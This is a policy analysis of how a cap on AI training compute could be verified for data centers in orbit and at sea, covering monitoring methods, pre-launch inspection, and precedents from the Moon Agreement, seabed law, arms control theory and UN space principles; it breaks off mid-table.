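Compute accounting would let a verifier rule out a banned training run without having to catch it in progress. The operator shows what its chips were doing until too few unexplained hours remain for such a run. A Starmind satellite with 70 H100-equivalents would need 167 days, about 9 percent of a five-year life, to reach the MIRI draft agreement's cap of 10^24 FLOP, so its operator would have to account for more than 91 percent of the chips' time. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need only 12 days, so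 its operator would have to account for over 99 percent.

### The proposed checks

The simplest check is for inspectors to read the code running on the chips. Scher and Thiergart note that this needs little new technology, but it exposes trade secrets, and inspectors may struggle to confirm they are seeing the real code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that developers submit the code for training runs on monitored clusters. Inspectors could review it in an office, but this would not prove that a satellite was running the same code. Tamper-proof cameras can show whether anyone moves or rewires the chips. They would be useful on a ship but less so in orbit, where the operator can't reach the chips either.

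Sensors can also measure the electric current a chip draws, which follows different patterns in training and inference. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted the detector only to the declared work, so that it would flag anything else. It caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Two earlier studies that Kimpson cites built detectors to recognize training instead. These were 97 and 98 percent accurate overall, but detection fell as low as 43 percent for some disguised training.

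In 2024, Scher and Thiergart suggested comparing power use with a baseline, and Kimpson's result makes the idea more credible. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) also found that an external power meter could detect training hidden in work declared as inference. But Kimpson tested only a single chip, a small model and an operator who did not adapt to the detector. The detector can also miss later training if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier records the baseline.

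Engineers could install a satellite's sensors and record the baseline before launch. Each major change in the workload would need a new baseline, and an inspector would have to confirm what the chips were running while it was recorded. At Kimpson's rate, 70 chips would produce about eight false alarms an hour, although that rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm. An inspector could examine a machine on land after an alarm, but for a satellite, the verifier could only ask for records.

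Network checks rely on the heavy traffic among chips during training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture a cluster's traffic for later verification, though the design is still schematic. Such a gateway might suit a satellite because all of a satellite's outside traffic passes through a few laser and radio links.

A verifier could also limit traffic between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. Text answers would still get through, but the much larger corrections that chips exchange in training would not. This needs special network equipment and a way to confirm that nobody has changed it, but no access to code. But it would not enforce a cap as low as the MIRI draft's. A group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP on its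 own in about 91 days, and a Starmind satellite might have fewer chips than one group.

Re-running requires the operator to keep detailed records of each job, including saved copies of the model. A verifier then repeats small parts of the job in a data center that both sides trust and compares the results. Nobody has to visit the original chips, so the method could work for a satellite that sent its records to the ground. It only confirms that the declared work took place, so Baker and colleagues would combine it with sensors that estimate total computing to rule out undeclared work. But chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so the declared total can be lower than the real one, and an operator could try to hide other work in the difference.

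The most ambitious check is a secure processor built into each AI chip or placed beside it in a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the operator's declaration, restrict which other chips it communicates with, or stop the chip when a license expires. Scher and Thiergart add that a verifier would not need to know where the chip was. This makes the method the best suited to orbit, but also the most dependent on the security of its hardware. If someone found a flaw in that hardware, nobody could replace it on a satellite.

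Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies can also reveal violations. These methods would still work for an orbital cluster because its engineers live on the ground. Baker and colleagues consider them the most readily available, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

The development times below are mostly Scher and Thiergart's estimates from 2024. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on chip-based mechanisms. The last column is an inference.

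| Check | What it needs at the cluster | Development time | Would it work in orbit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors reading code | People with access to the machines | Little or none | No |
| Cameras | Tamper-proof cameras | Little or none | Yes, but with little to watch |
| Power sensors with a baseline | Sensors, and code access for each baseline | Under 2 years | Partly |
| Bandwidth limits | Special network equipment | Under 1 year | Yes, if built in before launch |
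| Re-running declared work | Detailed records of each job | 1 to 5 years | Yes, but only for declared work |
| Secure processors | New chips or sealed add-on hardware | 2 to 5 years | Yes, if they are secure |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Nothing | Little or none | Yes |

### Inspecting satellites before launch

Inspectors can examine a satellite before launch even if they can't visit it in orbit. An article in the National Law Review suggests certifying orbital data centers before deployment and using remote attestation, in which a machine proves cryptographically what software it is running.

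Proposals to inspect payloads are much older than orbital computing. In March 1987, the Soviet Union proposed at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that international inspectors check everything launched into space. The Soviet Union's *Establishment of an International System of Verification of the Non-Deployment of Weapons* (1988) described an International Space Inspectorate with permanent teams at every launch site. Inspectors would begin checking each object before technicians mounted it on the rocket, and could also visit agreed factories, laboratories and storage sites.

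A state that suspected a secret launch could ask for an explanation. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the Inspectorate could order a special inspection, which the suspected state had to allow without delay. This rule was much stronger than the Seabed Treaty's, which lets an identified owner refuse. The proposal left some numbers blank, including the days of notice before a launch, and had no procedure for checking an object again in orbit. The lack of later checks mattered less for weapons than it would for computers, because a satellite launched without a weapon could hardly acquire one later.

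The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Propose Monitors for All Space Launches* reported that Western delegates thought the Soviet plan to monitor all space launches was largely aimed at the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American research program on missile defense in space. American officials questioned whether the offer was serious. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that Washington also accused Moscow of researching space weapons itself, which Moscow denied.

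Spar Aerospace's *PAXSAT 'A'* (1985), written for the Canadian foreign ministry, examined how one satellite could observe another. According to Peace Magazine, an international body would operate PAXSAT A to look for weapons in orbit. A satellite like PAXSAT A could photograph an orbital cluster's solar panels and radiators, but the photographs would not show what its chips were computing.

Governments adopted neither the Inspectorate nor PAXSAT A, and the simplest explanation is that both were meant to verify a ban on weapons in space that governments never agreed to. *Challenges of Multilateral Negotiation and Space Security* (Stojak) describes the Geneva talks as deadlocked, without an agreed work plan since 1998. In June 2006, the United States declared its right to continue developing space weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will (2006), a disarmament campaign group. Canada presented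 PAXSAT A to the Conference again that month, according to a document list from the same group.

An AI agreement could revive the Soviet plan and have inspectors count chips, record serial numbers and test the links between machines. The number of satellites would make this difficult. At more than 80,000 Starmind satellites a year, inspectors would have to check about 220 a day. Via Satellite's *June/July 2026 Issue* (2026) reports that Starcloud plans a constellation of another 88,000.

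Inspectors would probably have to check random samples. If 1 percent of a year's satellites contained undeclared chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If only ten of the year's 80,000 satellites did, the same sample would miss all ten about 96 percent of the time. Each of those ten could be powerful enough to complete a banned run alone. Sampling would therefore deter large-scale cheating but not a few hidden violations.

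### What a seal would prove over five years

After inspecting a satellite, officials could seal it to show whether anyone opened it before launch. Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. In orbit, the operator can't easily add chips unless it sends a servicing robot or docks new modules, as Starcloud plans to do. The chip count before launch is therefore good evidence of the satellite's maximum computing capacity.

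That maximum could still be far too high. Over five years, 70 H100-equivalents could perform about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for nearly 11 banned runs. Even if chips failed at the rate Forethought assumes, the satellite could complete eight.

A seal would also not show what software the chips are running. Operators need to send updates by radio to fix faults and load new models, and they could send a training program the same way. They could also use the satellite's laser links to combine its chips with those on other satellites.

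The rules could also change during the satellite's life. Scher and colleagues consider lowering the limit for a covered chip cluster from 16 H100-equivalents to eight. A satellite launched legally with 12 before that change would become a covered cluster in orbit, and nobody could move it to a declared facility.

At sea, inspectors could recheck a cluster by raising the pod or calling the vessel into port. But the operator could also reach the hardware, so inspectors would have to examine the seals regularly.

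### Switching off chips that nobody can verify

The MIRI draft falls back on powering off chips that nobody can verify, with inspectors or other approved methods continually confirming that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable because the operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. But they assume that every chip is in a facility under the agreement's control.

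In orbit, the solar panels keep producing electricity, and inspectors can't disconnect them. They would have to rely on the operator to send a shutdown command, but could check the result from the temperature of the radiators. A panel with an emissivity of 0.9 that absorbs 137 watts per square meter and radiates from both sides would settle at:

(137 ÷ (2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10^-8))^(1/4) ≈ 191 kelvin, or about -82°C

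A satellite's radiator panel might be at 27°C with the chips running and much colder with them off, although heat from other equipment would keep a real radiator somewhat warmer after a shutdown. An infrared sensor could in principle confirm the shutdown of a few large satellites. Watching thousands continuously would be much harder, and an operator could restart the chips by radio between observations.

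A switch installed before launch would be more reliable. For example, it could disconnect the chips unless it received a daily coded message from the agreement's officials. The draft lists remote deactivation as a possible method. Baker and colleagues urge caution with devices that both verify and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Otherwise, one government could shut down a rival's satellites.

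Until a secure switch or remote monitoring exists, the fallback of powering chips off would in effect ban covered chip clusters in orbit. An owner on land or at sea could restart the chips by admitting inspectors, but a satellite's owner could not. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that powering chips off makes restraint much more expensive because it ends the income from inference.

### Three possible rules for orbit

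The best argument for banning large clusters is that a ban could start before anyone has worked out how to monitor them remotely. Inspectors could enforce it at launch sites without learning what any company computes. Governments would give up least by adopting the ban early, because they would have more to lose with every satellite launched.

A rule could allow only designs that can't train large models, which would let companies sell inference from orbit. Inspectors could check the design once, before launch, and the operator would find it hard to rewire afterward. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips suited only to inference could take one to four years to develop, but warn that people could easily adapt some current inference chips for training.

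Another design would divide a satellite's chips into isolated groups. Six H100s working alone would need more than five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and their 480 gigabytes of memory could hold several copies of a 120-billion-parameter model. But a single newer chip might be more powerful than six H100s, so this design might require older or deliberately slowed chips. It would also fail if developers learned to train efficiently over slow links. Even an isolated group of six could pass the draft's lower limit for post-training, 10^23 FLOP, in about 195 days. The draft already allows an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s on the ground, which could do so in 73 days.

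**Allowing clusters with built-in monitoring** would permit the widest range of uses, including approved training runs, and officials could update the limits by radio as the cap changed. A license that expired automatically would also stop the chips if an operator left the agreement or cut off contact. But the necessary hardware does not yet exist in a form that rival governments could trust, and a single flaw could affect every satellite that used it.

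A ban is the only one of these rules that governments could enforce with current technology. They could exempt designs that pass independent testing, to give companies a reason to develop inference-only or securely monitored satellites. A complete ban would be harder to justify at sea, because inspectors can reach the machines and use existing methods.

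## Why major powers accepted the early bans and refused the Moon Agreement

Any limit on AI computing in the commons would need the consent of the United States and China. Between 1959 and 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted three arms control treaties for the commons. They refused the Moon Agreement of 1979, although it had stronger inspection rules than the Outer Space Treaty.

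The major powers gave up very little by accepting the early bans, which came before anyone had deployed the forbidden weapons. On March 18, 1969, President Richard Nixon told the American delegation in Geneva to seek talks on a seabed ban. His reason, as quoted by Atomic Archive, was to "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start".

But early timing did not save the Moon Agreement. Nobody was mining the Moon in 1979, and nobody is today.

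### What the Moon Agreement asked for

Argentina, France and Poland proposed a treaty on the Moon in the UN's space committee in 1969, and the Soviet Union circulated a draft in May 1971. McGill University's commentary *The Moon Agreement* cites a declassified American memorandum from that September, which described the Soviet draft as "largely a time consumer" because it repeated much of the Outer Space Treaty. The United States decided to support the draft anyway. The commentary suggests that both superpowers mainly wanted to keep the committee busy. That may be true of 1971, but the memorandum came from the office that ran America's spy satellites, and the State Department was still defending the finished treaty in 1980.

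The UN General Assembly adopted the *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (the Moon Agreement) on December 5, 1979. Article 15 opens all vehicles, equipment and stations on the Moon to other parties, which must give reasonable notice of a visit. The Outer Space Treaty has a similar rule but makes it depend on reciprocity. The Moon Agreement also requires a state suspected of a breach to begin consultations without delay, and any other party may join them. If the talks fail, a party can ask the UN Secretary-General for help without the other side's consent, but the Secretary-General cannot impose a solution.

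The treaty counts orbits around the Moon as part of the Moon, so this right arguably covers satellites there. It does not cover satellites around the Earth.

The dispute was about Article 11, which makes the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". No state, company or person may own resources that are still in place. The parties also promise to set up an international regime to govern mining once it is about to become feasible. The regime would have to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that had helped explore the Moon. The treaty leaves everything else about the regime to later negotiations.

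### The campaign against it in the United States

The Carter administration co-sponsored the UN resolution that adopted the Moon Agreement. The L-5 Society, a group of about 4,000 people, led the opposition. According to Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm*, they hoped to build a space colony out of lunar materials. Their lobbyist, Leigh Ratiner, had also represented the mining company Kennecott Copper. Ratiner (1979), in *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*, warned a congressional subcommittee against signing.

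Industry also opposed the treaty. The conglomerate United Technologies bought newspaper advertisements claiming that the treaty would lead to "socializing the moon", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Moon Treaty' seen bar to private role in space*. The National Space Society lists the Aerospace Industries Association among the opponents. In an advertisement in L5 News (1980), the society's magazine, opponents predicted that governments would make every investment decision through a UN-type organization.

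Supporters, including the State Department, replied that the treaty set no rules for mining and only committed its parties to negotiate them later (Multinational Monitor, 1980). *The Moon Treaty* (1980), in The Christian Science Monitor, defended the treaty and added that it left room for private companies as well as governments. Both readings were fair, but neither resolved the investors' worry that a company would have to spend heavily on lunar mining before it knew what it would be allowed to keep.

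By March 1980 no member of Congress had publicly supported the treaty, according to L5 News' *Moon Treaty Update* (1980). At Senate hearings that July, the State Department's legal adviser, Roberts Owen, conceded that the United States would not sign before the following year (L5 News, *Moon Treaty Hearings*, 1980), and it never did.

The L-5 Society claimed much of the credit for keeping the United States out of the Moon Agreement. Lobbying in Washington cannot explain why the Soviet Union, which had written the first draft, also stayed out. Both countries had the technology to reach the Moon, so they had the most to lose from sharing its resources. The American campaign against the agreement was about mining and property, so the refusal is not evidence that inspections were the obstacle.

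The treaty took effect in 1984 and has 17 parties, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*. None of them has launched people into space on its own rockets. France, Guatemala, India and Romania signed but never ratified.

### Saudi Arabia's withdrawal and the Artemis Accords

Saudi Arabia joined the Moon Agreement in 2012. In July 2022 it signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for exploring the Moon and other celestial bodies. On January 5, 2023, it became the first country to give notice of withdrawal from any of the five UN space treaties, and it left a year later.

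The Saudi government gave no reason for withdrawing from the Moon Agreement. Finnigan (2023) suggests that Article 11 could have been the motive, which fits the timing. But signing the Artemis Accords does not require a country to leave the agreement. Tech Times' *Artemis Accords Update* (2026) lists at least 11 of the agreement's 17 parties among the Accords' signatories, and Australia has told the UN that it considers the two compatible. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* showed no further withdrawals as of June 2026.

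The United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a political commitment rather than a treaty, in October 2020. SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* explains that they apply only to governments' civil activities. They would therefore not cover a commercial constellation like Starmind, or a military one.

The Artemis Accords' resource clause, quoted in Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty*, affirms that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", which the Outer Space Treaty forbids. Signatories also intend to use their experience to help develop international rules. They can therefore start mining before those rules exist, whereas the Moon Agreement can be read as requiring an international regime first.

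The Accords also provide for safety zones, areas around a lunar operation where signatories notify each other and coordinate to avoid harmful interference. A zone is supposed to be temporary and no larger than the operation requires. A zone around a permanent base could in practice keep others away from the best sites, even though it does not give anyone ownership.

Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory of the Artemis Accords on October 19, 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). China and Russia have not signed. They are planning their own lunar base, the International Lunar Research Station, and China has set up an organization for countries that want to take part. Thailand and Senegal have signed up to both programs.

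In six years, the Artemis Accords have gained more than four times as many signatories as the Moon Agreement has parties after 47 years. But the Accords are much less demanding, because they are not legally binding. A nonbinding AI agreement could likewise attract many signatures without stopping any training runs.

### How the seabed mining rules were repaired

States have rescued a rejected regime before. The 1982 law of the sea convention, like the Moon Agreement, declared the resources of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, and it created the International Seabed Authority to manage them. The United States, the United Kingdom and West Germany refused to sign, and most other industrial states did not ratify. By late 1993 the convention had enough ratifications to take effect, but nearly all came from developing countries, which could not have paid for the Authority alone.

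In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement that rewrote the mining rules, keeping the common heritage principle but removing most of what industrial states had objected to.

| Subject | 1982 rules | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mining technology | Companies could have to sell it to the Authority's own mining enterprise | No such duty |
| Production | Limits to protect mines on land | No such limits |
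| The Authority's enterprise | Member states had to help finance it | It must begin with joint ventures, and states need not finance it |
| Later changes | A review conference could eventually bind states that disagreed | That power no longer applies |
| American role | No guaranteed seat on the Authority's council | A guaranteed seat if the United States joins |

Germany, Japan, France, China, Russia and the United Kingdom had all joined the convention by the end of 1997. The 1994 agreement revised the convention largely to meet American objections. The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it, and the country has not joined the convention.

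The case suggests that states object less to a principle than to what it would require of them. It also shows how long it can take to fix a treaty's terms. The 12-year delay did little harm because commercial mining of the deep seabed had not begun, but 12 years of unrestricted AI training would defeat the purpose of a cap.

### When rivals can check each other safely

Rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even though limits could spare them an expensive arms race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Each side must see enough to catch cheating, but what it sees may also help it win a war.

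In their model, one state can arm secretly while another tries to detect it. An agreement without inspections can hold if:

d × [p + q(1 − p)] × S ≥ d × p × G − k

In this formula, p is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and q is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement saves the two sides by avoiding an arms race or war. G is how much more the cheater gets if it succeeds than if the agreement collapses. k is the cost of trying, and d discounts the future. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose from being found out, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

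A more valuable prize requires better monitoring. With invented values of d = 0.99, p = 0.1, S = 10 and k = 1, the rival must be able to detect about 22 percent of unfinished efforts in each period if G is 40, and about 44 percent if G is 60.

An arms control agreement needs inspections when states cannot verify compliance well enough with their own sensors and spies. It can then work only if the inspections reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing too much other information.

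In 1922 and 1930, Britain, the United States, Japan and other naval powers agreed to limit large warships. They did so without inspectors because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. The great powers failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces between the world wars. Those limits would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen.

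The talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s show that better procedures can ease the trade-off. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept them itself. Negotiators settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

The theory also fits the early treaties on the global commons. The superpowers allowed inspections of their Antarctic stations, which held few military secrets, but not of their seabed installations, where the United States had listening devices to protect.

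Coe and Vaynman's theory explains the Moon Agreement less well. Visits to lunar stations threatened few secrets, and both superpowers had already accepted them in 1967. The theory concerns rivals who would both gain from restraint if they could verify each other's compliance, but the treaty's American opponents thought the restraint itself was a bad deal.

### When military and civilian uses look alike

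A related theory explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than others. States need closer inspections when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, and inspectors are more likely to see unrelated secrets when it has many uses. The trade-off is worst for technologies with both features.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: limits without inspectors | Nuclear fuel production: limits with close inspection |
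| **Many uses** | Warships between the world wars: limits without inspectors | Antisatellite weapons from the 1970s: three rounds of failed talks |

Biological weapons are a partial exception. They belong in the worst category because laboratories use much of the same equipment for medicine, yet states banned them in 1972. The ban has no inspections, however, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a large scale.

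A technology can also move from one category to another. In the 1960s satellites were few and specialized, so American officials thought they could recognize a nuclear weapon in orbit. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the Space Shuttle covered by any ban on antisatellite weapons. This supports Nixon's case for acting early, because a technology may become harder to control as its uses multiply.

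Missiles, by contrast, became easier to limit. A proposed freeze failed in 1964, when Soviet missiles and space rockets still shared boosters and launch sites. By the 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets. Coe and Vaynman instead credit better spy satellites for the success of the later talks. Both changes probably helped. To make an AI agreement easier to verify, states could similarly improve monitoring or require chips for answering queries to be visibly different from chips for training.

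### Why computing is a harder case

No source for either theory tests it on a training cap, so the following is inference. AI chips fall into the worst category for arms control because companies and armed forces can use the same chips, and a single cluster may hold many unrelated secrets.

A cap would apply to military and civilian training alike, so inspectors would not need to know who planned to use a model or for what. They would still have to determine whether computers were training a model or answering queries.

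A ban on all large clusters in orbit would be easier to check than a cap. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option for the 1930s, when the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, civilian and military. That ban would have been easy to check but perhaps too costly for their economies. An orbital ban today would cost far less because companies could still build clusters on land.

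A neutral inspectorate could reduce the risk to secrets if it reported only whether a state was complying. But governments would have to trust it, and Coe and Vaynman note that the CIA penetrated UN inspection teams in Iraq in the 1990s. China and the United States could each fear that spies would infiltrate inspections of their computing clusters in the same way.

Article 11 of the Moon Agreement required states to accept a mining regime whose rules had not been written. The MIRI draft agreement would similarly let officials lower its training limits later, so companies could not know what would remain legal. Vetoes would give the United States and China more protection than Article 11 did. Their companies would have less protection, and AI companies have far more money and influence than the L-5 Society, which lobbied against the Moon Agreement, had.

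Fear of the technology is the strongest reason to expect a different outcome. A government that thought it would lose control of a superintelligence would gain little by building one secretly, so G in Coe and Vaynman's formula would be small and an agreement would need less monitoring. If a government expected to keep control, G would be enormous, and it might cheat despite a high risk of detection. Whether the major powers could accept a cap therefore depends heavily on whether they believe they could control a superintelligence.

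### The politics of AI limits in 2026

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in the US Congress to halt construction of new AI data centers until national safeguards were in place. An open letter on pacing AI followed in July.

Governments have so far preferred voluntary measures and talks. On September 25, after a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is not legally enforceable. Like the Artemis Accords, it was easy to sign partly because the signatories could later abandon most of what it required. The dialogue with China could eventually lead to binding limits, but agreeing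 to talk is weak evidence that either country would accept them.

In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to sign arms control agreements. Some rivals choose light monitoring as a hedge, while those that expect deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. The argument explains why an agreement might come suddenly but offers no way to predict when.

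Interests like those that helped defeat the Moon Agreement are already forming around orbital computing. The FCC approved Starmind in November, so SpaceX now has a license that it has reason to defend.

Countries without such companies have different interests. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* calls for a moratorium on large orbital data centers until international rules give developing countries a say. It argues that a few corporations are taking up orbits that belong to everyone. This is close to the common heritage argument, and the United States would probably resist it for the same reasons as in 1980. A moratorium based on the danger of unmonitored AI would not require anyone to share profits, so the major powers might accept it more readily.

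## Non-binding UN principles for particular space technologies

Governments that refuse a treaty will sometimes accept non-binding principles. The UN has adopted such principles for several civil uses of space since 1982. Its principles on nuclear power sources are the closest model for AI chips in orbit, because they govern a hazardous component inside an otherwise lawful satellite.

States negotiate these texts in the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which decides by consensus, so any member can block a text. The General Assembly can adopt one by majority vote, but its resolutions on such subjects are only recommendations.

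| Subject | Year | How states adopted the text | Main provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct television broadcasting | 1982 | General Assembly vote: 107 for, 13 against, 13 abstentions | Broadcast to another country only after consultation and under an agreement |
| Remote sensing | 1986 | General Assembly, without a vote | Give states access to satellite data about their own territory |
| Nuclear power sources | 1992 | General Assembly, without a vote | Assess safety before launch and warn of re-entry |
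| Space debris | 2007 | Consensus in COPUOS, then General Assembly endorsement | Avoid creating debris and clear crowded orbits after a mission |
| Long-term sustainability | 2019 | Consensus in COPUOS | Share orbital data and check for possible collisions, among 21 guidelines |

### Broadcasting and remote sensing

According to a United Nations report from the period, a COPUOS subcommittee was drafting principles on both broadcasting and remote sensing in the late 1970s. Many developing countries argued that foreign satellites should not beam television into a country without its consent, and that a country should have some control over satellite images of its territory.

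In an article from the early 1980s, Jakhu sets out the case for requiring a receiving country's consent to satellite television broadcasts. Supporters argued that news and entertainment flowed mainly from rich countries to poor ones, and that unregulated satellite television would make the imbalance much worse. Western governments replied that a consent rule would let governments censor foreign broadcasts.

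The UN General Assembly's *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites for International Direct Television Broadcasting* (1982) kept the consent rule in substance. Under them, a state must notify the countries that would receive a planned service and consult any that ask, and it may start the service only on the basis of agreements. The General Assembly adopted the text against the votes of Western states, as *Das Satellitendirektfernsehen und die Vereinten Nationen* (1984) notes. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan were among the 13 opponents.

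Satellite channels spread across Europe and Asia over the next two decades, mostly without such agreements. In *Broadcasting*, a paper on satellite services over the high seas, Brisibe (2003) still described the dispute as unresolved 21 years after the vote.

The remote sensing principles dropped the demand for consent. Instead, a country can obtain data about its own territory on a nondiscriminatory basis and at reasonable cost. All sides could accept that. The United States made part of it binding in 1992, when Congress required licensed American operators to offer governments unprocessed data about their own territory on reasonable terms.

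The broadcasting principles were probably weakened because the countries best able to broadcast by satellite rejected the main rule, not because the principles were put to a vote. A consensus text would have had to leave that rule out. States that wanted principles on computing in orbit would also have to choose between outvoting the countries that objected and dropping the rules they objected to. A majority could outvote the United States in the General Assembly, but American companies own most of the planned satellites.

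### The crash of Cosmos 954

On January 24, 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 fell out of orbit over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. A small nuclear reactor had powered its equipment, including a radar for tracking ships. At the end of a mission, the Soviet Union normally moved such reactors to a higher orbit, where they could stay for centuries while their radioactivity declined, but this time the maneuver failed.

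The Soviet government had not warned Canada that the satellite might come down there. Canadian and American teams searched a huge area of snow and ice for months. Canada claimed about C$6 million of its costs under the 1972 Space Liability Convention. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million in full and final settlement.

The settlement left unclear whether the convention, which covers injury and damage to property, also covers the cost of finding and removing debris from almost empty land. The UN's nuclear principles later expressly included the costs of search, recovery and clean-up in the compensation.

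Terekhov (1993), in *Review and Revision of the Principles*, traces the principles to this crash, almost 15 years before their adoption. National experts first studied how states used nuclear power in space, and in 1983 COPUOS asked them for technical safety criteria. According to UNOOSA, the discussions and negotiations took about a decade. Another Soviet reactor satellite fell in 1983, while these talks were under way.

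### What the nuclear principles require

The UN General Assembly's *Principles Relevant to the Use of Nuclear Power Sources in Outer Space* (1992) cover devices that generate electricity on board, but not nuclear propulsion. States should use nuclear power only for missions that other energy sources cannot reasonably support, such as flights far from the Sun. Reactors may operate in low orbits only if the operator stores them in a sufficiently high orbit afterward. Operators may not start a reactor before it reaches its operating orbit.

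Before launch, the state with jurisdiction and control over the satellite must work with the designers, builders, future operator and launch site provider to ensure a thorough safety assessment. The assessment covers every phase of the mission, including a failed launch and an accidental re-entry, and includes estimates of how likely each accident is and how much radiation could reach the public.

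The state must publish the results of the assessment before launch, with an approximate launch date where feasible, and tell the UN Secretary-General how other governments can obtain them. The principles do not require anyone's approval, so another government can read the assessment and object but cannot stop the launch.

If a satellite malfunctions and radioactive material might fall to Earth, the state must warn the countries concerned as soon as it knows. The warning identifies the satellite, gives the data needed to predict where it will land and describes the type, amount and probable form of the fuel. Canada lacked most of this information in 1978. The state must update the warning more often as re-entry approaches, answer questions promptly and, if debris lands, offer help.

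The General Assembly adopted the principles without a vote, but the United States had reservations. American experts considered parts of the safety criteria technically flawed, and the United States government said it would continue to follow its own standards. As part of the compromise, the principles included a clause saying that COPUOS would reopen them for revision within two years. According to UNOOSA, no other resolution from the committee has such a clause. COPUOS has never revised the principles, although it published a separate safety framework with the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2009.

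The effect of the principles is hard to tell. The Soviet Union launched its last known reactor satellites in the 1980s, before the UN adopted the principles, so they have hardly been tested on the technology that caused the crash. NASA publishes risk assessments for its plutonium-powered probes, but American environmental law would require this anyway.

### How voluntary rules gain force

The guidelines on space debris provide better evidence, because governments have turned them into license conditions and outsiders can measure the results. The 2007 UN guidelines call for operators to limit how long a dead satellite stays in low orbit, but set no number of years. Space agencies had separately agreed on a limit of 25 years.

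In September 2022 the FCC cut this to five years and made the limit binding for satellites it licenses. The rule took effect for satellites launched from late September 2024. It also applies to foreign satellites whose operators want to serve American customers, even if they never sought an American launch license.

The FCC has punished one company, the broadcaster DISH, for poor disposal. In 2023, DISH agreed to pay $150,000 because its satellite EchoStar-7 ran short of fuel and ended up 122 kilometers above its working orbit, instead of the 300 kilometers in its disposal plan. The sum was tiny for DISH, but the FCC could not have demanded anything under the UN guidelines alone.

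Other governments have done something similar. At a COPUOS subcommittee meeting in April 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Outer Space* (2026), Britain said it had incorporated international good practice on debris into its regulatory requirements, and Japan said it had incorporated the UN guidelines into its national guidelines. Russia called the existing rules inadequate, partly because they are not legally binding and do not cover removing old debris.

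NASA's inspector general reported in 2021 that worldwide compliance with the 25-year limit had averaged 20 to 30 percent over the previous decade, below the 90 percent needed to slow the growth of debris. In 2025 the European Space Agency reported that about 90 percent of rocket bodies in low orbits were meeting the limit. The two figures count different objects, so they cannot be compared directly. Some objects comply without any effort by their owners because thin air at low altitudes drags them down within a few years.

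UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives Starmind's planned altitudes as 500 to 1,002 kilometers. A dead satellite near the bottom of that range would usually fall within several years, but one near the top could stay up for centuries, so to meet the rule SpaceX would have to steer it down while its engine still worked.

Voluntary rules have been weakest where they restrict the military. The debris guidelines call on states to avoid deliberately destroying satellites in ways that create long-lived debris. Russia joined the consensus on them in 2007 but blew up one of its own satellites in 2021. The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space, calls for urgent actions to prevent arms race* reports that 38 countries have pledged not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. Of the four countries that have destroyed a satellite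 with a missile, the United States has made the pledge, but China, India and Russia have not.

### What principles for computing in orbit might require

No government has proposed UN principles for orbital computing modeled on those for nuclear power sources in space, so this sketch is an inference. Their purpose would be to let other states know before launch what a satellite could compute.

| Nuclear principles | A version for computing |
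|---|---|
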